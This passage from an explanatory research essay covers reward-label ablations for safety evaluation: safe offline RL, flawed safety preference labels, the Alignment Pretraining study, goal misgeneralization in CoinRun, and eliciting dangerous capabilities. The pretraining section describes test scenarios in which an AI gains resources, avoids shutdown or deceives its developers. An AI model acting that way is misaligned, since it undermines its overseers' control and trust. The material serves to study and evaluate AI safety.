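ATAC was safe on more datasets than the best specialised methods, but the count is fragile. Five of its nine safe results lie between 0.94 and 1.00, and one is exactly 1.00. This is partly because the researchers tried four pessimism settings and reported the safe agent with the highest task reward, which will often be close to the limit. If no agent was safe, they reported the one with the lowest cost. They chose the specialised methods by the same rule, so the comparison is fair in that respect, but someone unable to measure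 safety costs could not have chosen the settings this way. Each result also uses only three seeds, and the researchers list too few runs to have retrained the chosen agents with new seeds.

ATAC earned less task reward than the specialised method on six of the nine datasets where it was safe, though sometimes only slightly less.

The experiment shows that a safety objective was not necessary on those nine datasets, but not how much of the safety came from the filter and how much from pessimism. Training ATAC on the unfiltered data would measure the filter's effect, and behaviour cloning on the filtered data would measure what pessimism added. Li and colleagues left behaviour cloning out of their comparison.

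### What the safety corollary guarantees

The experiment tests a corollary of the paper's main theorem. If the recordings cover only safe situations, and at least one safe policy stays within what they cover, then a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm will with high probability visit only safe situations, regardless of the reward labels. The people or policies that produced the recordings need not have behaved safely, because a filter can remove their mistakes from the recordings.

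However, a filter cannot supply a safe policy that the recordings lack. If every recorded route through a junction ended in a collision, deleting the collisions would leave only recordings that end at the junction. A policy that followed them would have no data on how to continue from there.

The guarantee also weakens over time. Let P(t) be the probability that the agent has left the data by step t. The theorem limits a discounted average of these probabilities:

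(1 − γ) × [P(0) + γP(1) + γ²P(2) + …] ≤ O(ι)

where γ is the discount factor and ι shrinks with more data and more pessimism. Since P(t) can never fall, it is at most the average divided by γᵗ. With a discount of 0.99 and an average of 1%, the chance of having left the data by step 100 is at most 2.7%. After about 460 steps the limit exceeds 100%, so the theorem no longer guarantees anything, although a hopper episode can last 1,000 steps. An agent may stay safe for much longer than this, as many of ATAC's hoppers did.

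Li and colleagues suspect that the circle tasks went badly because a safe policy is hard to learn from those datasets, and they note that the specialised methods struggled too. This explanation fits the car results better than those for the point robot, where the best specialised method had costs of 0.69 and 1.05, compared with 2.79 and 4.45 for ATAC. Deleting the unsafe steps may have removed data needed to learn a safe policy, or ATAC may have failed to find a safe policy that could still be learned from the remaining data. Training the specialised method on the filtered data would help distinguish these explanations.

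### Where the data gives no cover

Filtered data contains no recordings of how to get out of danger. If an unexpected push puts an agent trained on this data in a dangerous position, its response depends on how its network generalises. An evaluator can test this by starting the agent closer to an obstacle than any recorded robot came and counting how often it recovers. An ablation scored only in the usual environment would miss the problem, because the agents would all start from familiar positions, whether they were trained on true or wrong rewards.

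With some algorithms, filtering can make an agent less safe. When Li and colleagues deleted the records of falls from the expert hopper data but kept the true rewards, the average time CQL's hopper stayed up dropped from 907 steps to 18, and IQL's dropped from 993 to 238. ATAC's and PSPI's hoppers stayed up for more than 990 steps either way. The SafetyGymnasium experiment used only ATAC and PSPI, so its results may not extend to other algorithms.

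The constraint that keeps an agent near its recordings applies whether they are good or bad. If a hospital's records contain no case in which patients from one group received a certain treatment, a pessimistic algorithm will avoid giving them that treatment, even if the reward for a good outcome is very high. This is why Li and colleagues warn about social prejudice in recordings. They recommend that dataset publishers describe how they collected and cleaned their data.

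If an ablation finds that an unfair pattern is just as strong after training with all rewards set to zero as after training on the true reward, the evaluator has reason to look for the cause in the data. Li and colleagues also see a benefit in one-sided data, because a system might learn to avoid hateful speech or harm to patients without anyone first collecting examples of them.

### Safety labels for language models

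A language model may refuse harmful requests because of its safety labels or because of earlier training. To test this directly, researchers could train copies of the same model on safety preferences with correct, random or flipped labels, then count how often each copy refuses harmful and harmless requests. *CompassDPO* found that flipped labels weaken training on safety preferences, but the size of the effect depends on what the original labels mean.

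In two widely used datasets, the labels often do not separate safe answers from unsafe ones. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) used GPT-4o-mini to check both answers in each pair. In PKU-SafeRLHF, the preferred answer was unsafe in 82.2% of pairs, because the label marks the safer of two answers even when both are harmful. In HH-RLHF, the rejected answer was safe in 87.2% of pairs, because "rejected" there means less helpful. In one HH-RLHF pair, the preferred answer offers to help and the rejected answer refuses to give out a senator's home address. The paper kept only pairs with a safe preferred answer and an unsafe rejected one, which left 10,931 of 92,840, or about 12%.

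Flipping the original labels would therefore not reliably reverse the safety objective. For example, flipping the pair about the senator would teach the model to refuse. If correct and flipped labels from such a dataset led to similar refusal rates, this might be because the labels contained little information about safety, so an experimenter should check the pairs before flipping them.

A small gap can also mean that the training had no effect on the model's answers. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) describes three attempts to train a small Brazilian-Portuguese model with DPO, none of which stopped it from complying with harmful requests. In one attempt, the model learned to rank the training pairs almost perfectly but refused none of 16 new harmful requests. The paper attributes this to the model's strong existing tendency to comply and the small training set. The model would probably also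 have refused nothing if trained with flipped labels, so an ablation would have shown no gap.

DPO compares two given answers, so accuracy on training pairs can rise without a change in behaviour. If training makes a refusal a hundred times more likely, from one in a million to one in ten thousand, the margin improves but the model still almost never refuses. A safety ablation should therefore score the answers a model writes by itself. The starting model also matters. In *HarmRLVR* (2025), a reward for refusing made one model much safer but barely changed another.

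### Changing the pretraining data

The opposite experiment keeps the safety labels fixed and changes the earlier data. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four language models, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on data that differed in its discussion of AI. The first model's data was ordinary web text. For the second, the researchers removed most discussion of AI, which affected about 9% of the pretraining documents. For the other two, they added about 1% synthetic documents about AI systems in high-stakes situations to ordinary text. The AI systems behaved badly in one model's synthetic documents and well in the other's.

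The researchers tested the models on 4,174 questions, each with a scenario and two possible actions. The misaligned action would, for example, help an AI gain resources, avoid shutdown or deceive its developers. The researchers wrote the synthetic documents to match the scenarios in the questions based on articles, and wrote none to match the questions based on textbooks. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action before any post-training.

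| Pretraining data | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Misbehaving AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The article questions alone would be weak evidence. The researchers generated about 2,800 documents for each side of each question, so a model could have learned what to do in those particular scenarios. The textbook questions are a better test. The documents about well-behaved AI still made a large difference on those questions, but the documents about misbehaving AI did not raise the rate.

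A model that chose at random would pick the misaligned action half the time. A score of 51% therefore doesn't show that a model prefers misaligned actions, and 45% may reflect only a slight preference for aligned ones. Only the model trained on documents about well-behaved AI showed a strong preference.

Tice and colleagues then gave all four models the same post-training, which consisted of supervised training on 2.15 million conversations followed by DPO on 270,000 preference pairs. Both stages included safety examples. With a system prompt to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model chose the misaligned action 34% of the time on the article questions, and the model trained on text about well-behaved AI did so 9% of the time. Both models had the same safety labels and prompts, so the labels alone cannot explain the 25-point difference.

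After post-training, the model trained on added documents about misbehaving AI chose misaligned actions less often than the ordinary model. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to correct in later training. Filtering every bad example out of the training data is therefore not always the safest choice.

The main weakness is that the researchers trained each model only once, because of the cost. Their error bars only measure variation across eight versions of the prompt, so they don't show how much the results would change with another random seed. The 25-point difference is probably too large to be chance, but smaller differences might not be. The safety examples used in post-training mostly concerned misuse and toxic content, whereas the test concerned deception and power-seeking. The experiment is therefore better evidence about how models choose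 in scenarios involving deception and power-seeking than about whether they refuse harmful requests.

The test also doesn't measure what the safety labels contributed, because all four models received the same ones. To find out, an experimenter could post-train each model on correct, random and flipped safety labels. If the model trained on documents about well-behaved AI stayed safe with every kind of label while the ordinary model did not, those documents would be enough to produce the safe behaviour without correct labels.

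After pretraining, training a model on a narrow set of unsafe examples can make it misbehave much more widely. Tice and colleagues found that the good documents in their pretraining data did not prevent this.

### Telling one goal from another

Even if a safety score depends entirely on the reward labels, the system may have learned something other than the intended goal. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, demonstrated this with CoinRun, a simple platform game in which the agent avoids enemies and obstacles and earns a reward for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent still avoided obstacles well but usually ran past the coin to the end.

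A reward-label ablation would not have revealed the problem. This agent learned by trial and error, so with every reward set to zero, nothing would have trained it to reach either the coin or the end. Its score would have collapsed, which would have shown that the agent needed the labels, but not that it had learned from them to run to the right.

Suppose the experimenter replaces the coin reward with a reward of 10 for reaching the end. In the training levels, the agent reaches the coin and the end at the same moment, so the two rewards are numerically identical. Two copies of the agent, one trained on each reward with the same random draws, would be identical, so no score could show that the experimenter meant one reward to teach "get the coin" and the other "go right". Moving the coin in the test levels can separate the two goals.

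| What the agent does | Coin at the end | Coin elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Goes to the coin | High score | High score |
| Runs to the end | High score | Gets the coin only in passing |

Scores in the changed levels still need a baseline, or they might be mistaken for partial success. In *CoinRun* (2023), a repeat of the experiment, the trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels with the coin placed at random, while a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The paper suggests the trained agent may have done slightly better only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava, since it did not seek out the coin.

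Changing the training levels can correct the goal an agent learns without changing the reward. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents learned to find coins anywhere after training with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of the level. A little variety was not enough in a maze game where Langosco and colleagues placed the reward, a piece of cheese, at random within a region in one corner during training. The agents kept using location as a guide until that region was quite large.

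More varied recordings hurt the robot agents trained on wrong rewards, but they can help an agent trained on a correct reward learn which of several possible goals the reward refers to.

Sometimes the training data does not determine the correct answer. In another maze, Langosco and colleagues rewarded agents for reaching a yellow line, then offered them a yellow gem and a red line. The agents chose the gem 89% of the time. The training reward does not show whether that was a mistake, because the rewarded object had always been both yellow and a line.

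The same ambiguity can affect a safety test. If every harmful request in training contains alarming words and no harmless request does, a model can get the full reward by refusing whenever it sees those words. Flipping the labels would change its behaviour but would not show whether it had learned to respond to harmfulness or to the words. An evaluator could find out by testing it on harmless requests that contain alarming words and harmful requests that do not.

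### Dangerous-capability tests

Dangerous-capability tests estimate how much a model could help someone cause serious harm. A score that is too low may lead a developer to release a model without adequate safeguards. If training on random rewards raises the average score, as it did for some OLMo checkpoints, the original score understated what the model could do after a little more training.

That gain is only a lower bound, and it can be far smaller than the gain from training on correct answers. In the experiments by Mao and colleagues, an evaluator who used only random rewards at the end of pretraining would have missed about 75 of the 79.5 points that correct rewards added. A flat result is therefore not reassuring, and an evaluator should also train on correct answers where they are available. The advantage of random rewards is that they don't require training on hazardous answers.

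The average score may also underestimate what a malicious user could achieve if they can recognise a good result, because they could train several copies and keep the best one. The best run's score is not a fair measure of what random rewards achieve alone, but it may be closer to what such a user could obtain.

Even a gain that comes only from answer format matters in a safety evaluation. A person could already have read the correct answers that the marking program missed, so the original score underestimated the danger. Marking the untrained model's answers more leniently on format would fix this without training.

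The OLMo results provide little direct evidence about dangerous capabilities. Mao and colleagues tested arithmetic, short programs and questions about invented facts, and the same model responded differently to each. After 462 billion tokens of pretraining, correct rewards raised its accuracy to 97.5% on the invented facts but only 8.5% on arithmetic. Mao and colleagues also excluded post-trained models because the earlier training would have made the results hard to interpret. Most models that people can use have had such training, and Shao and colleagues found that models already trained with reinforcement learning improved very little with nearly any reward.

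Random rewards can also lower a score. When Wu and colleagues trained a Llama model on wrong rewards, its accuracy on new arithmetic problems fell below its starting level. An evaluator should therefore report scores from before and after training, and base the estimate of danger on the highest score that was measured well.

### Cost and access

A small research group could run the robot experiments. Each of Li and colleagues' main runs took about 5.5 hours on a rented machine with one graphics processor. Training one algorithm on one dataset with true, zero, random and negated rewards, with ten seeds each, would take about 220 hours. Much of the computing time goes to tuning and to covering many datasets. Li and colleagues' full set of experiments took about 83,000 machine-hours, not counting the Decision Transformer.

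Pretraining experiments take far more computing time. Each of Tice and colleagues' four models took about 20,000 H100 hours, so training each with ten seeds would take 800,000. However, much of the effect does not require pretraining from the start. The researchers also trained a model that received the documents about well-behaved AI only in a final stage of one billion tokens. After post-training, it chose the misaligned action 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for the model trained on such documents throughout. If computing time is proportional to the number of tokens, the final stage would take about 36 H100 hours.

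For a closed model, the main obstacle is access rather than money. An ablation requires the model's weights, training procedure and reward labels, and usually only the developer has all three. Outsiders can test the finished model's behaviour, for example with harmless questions that contain alarming words, but they cannot find out how it would have behaved with different labels. A developer could supervise outside evaluators while they train copies. It could also run the experiment itself after the evaluators have set the replacement labels, the number of seeds and the margin, and then give the evaluators all the answers to mark.

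Company and government researchers have taken part in open experiments of this kind. Li and colleagues included Microsoft researchers, and one of Tice's co-authors works at the UK AI Security Institute. Tice and colleagues have released their models, data and test questions, so other groups could post-train the four models on correct and flipped safety labels without repeating the pretraining. Supervised post-training used about four billion tokens per model, which would take roughly 145 H100 hours at the same rate. DPO would take additional compute.
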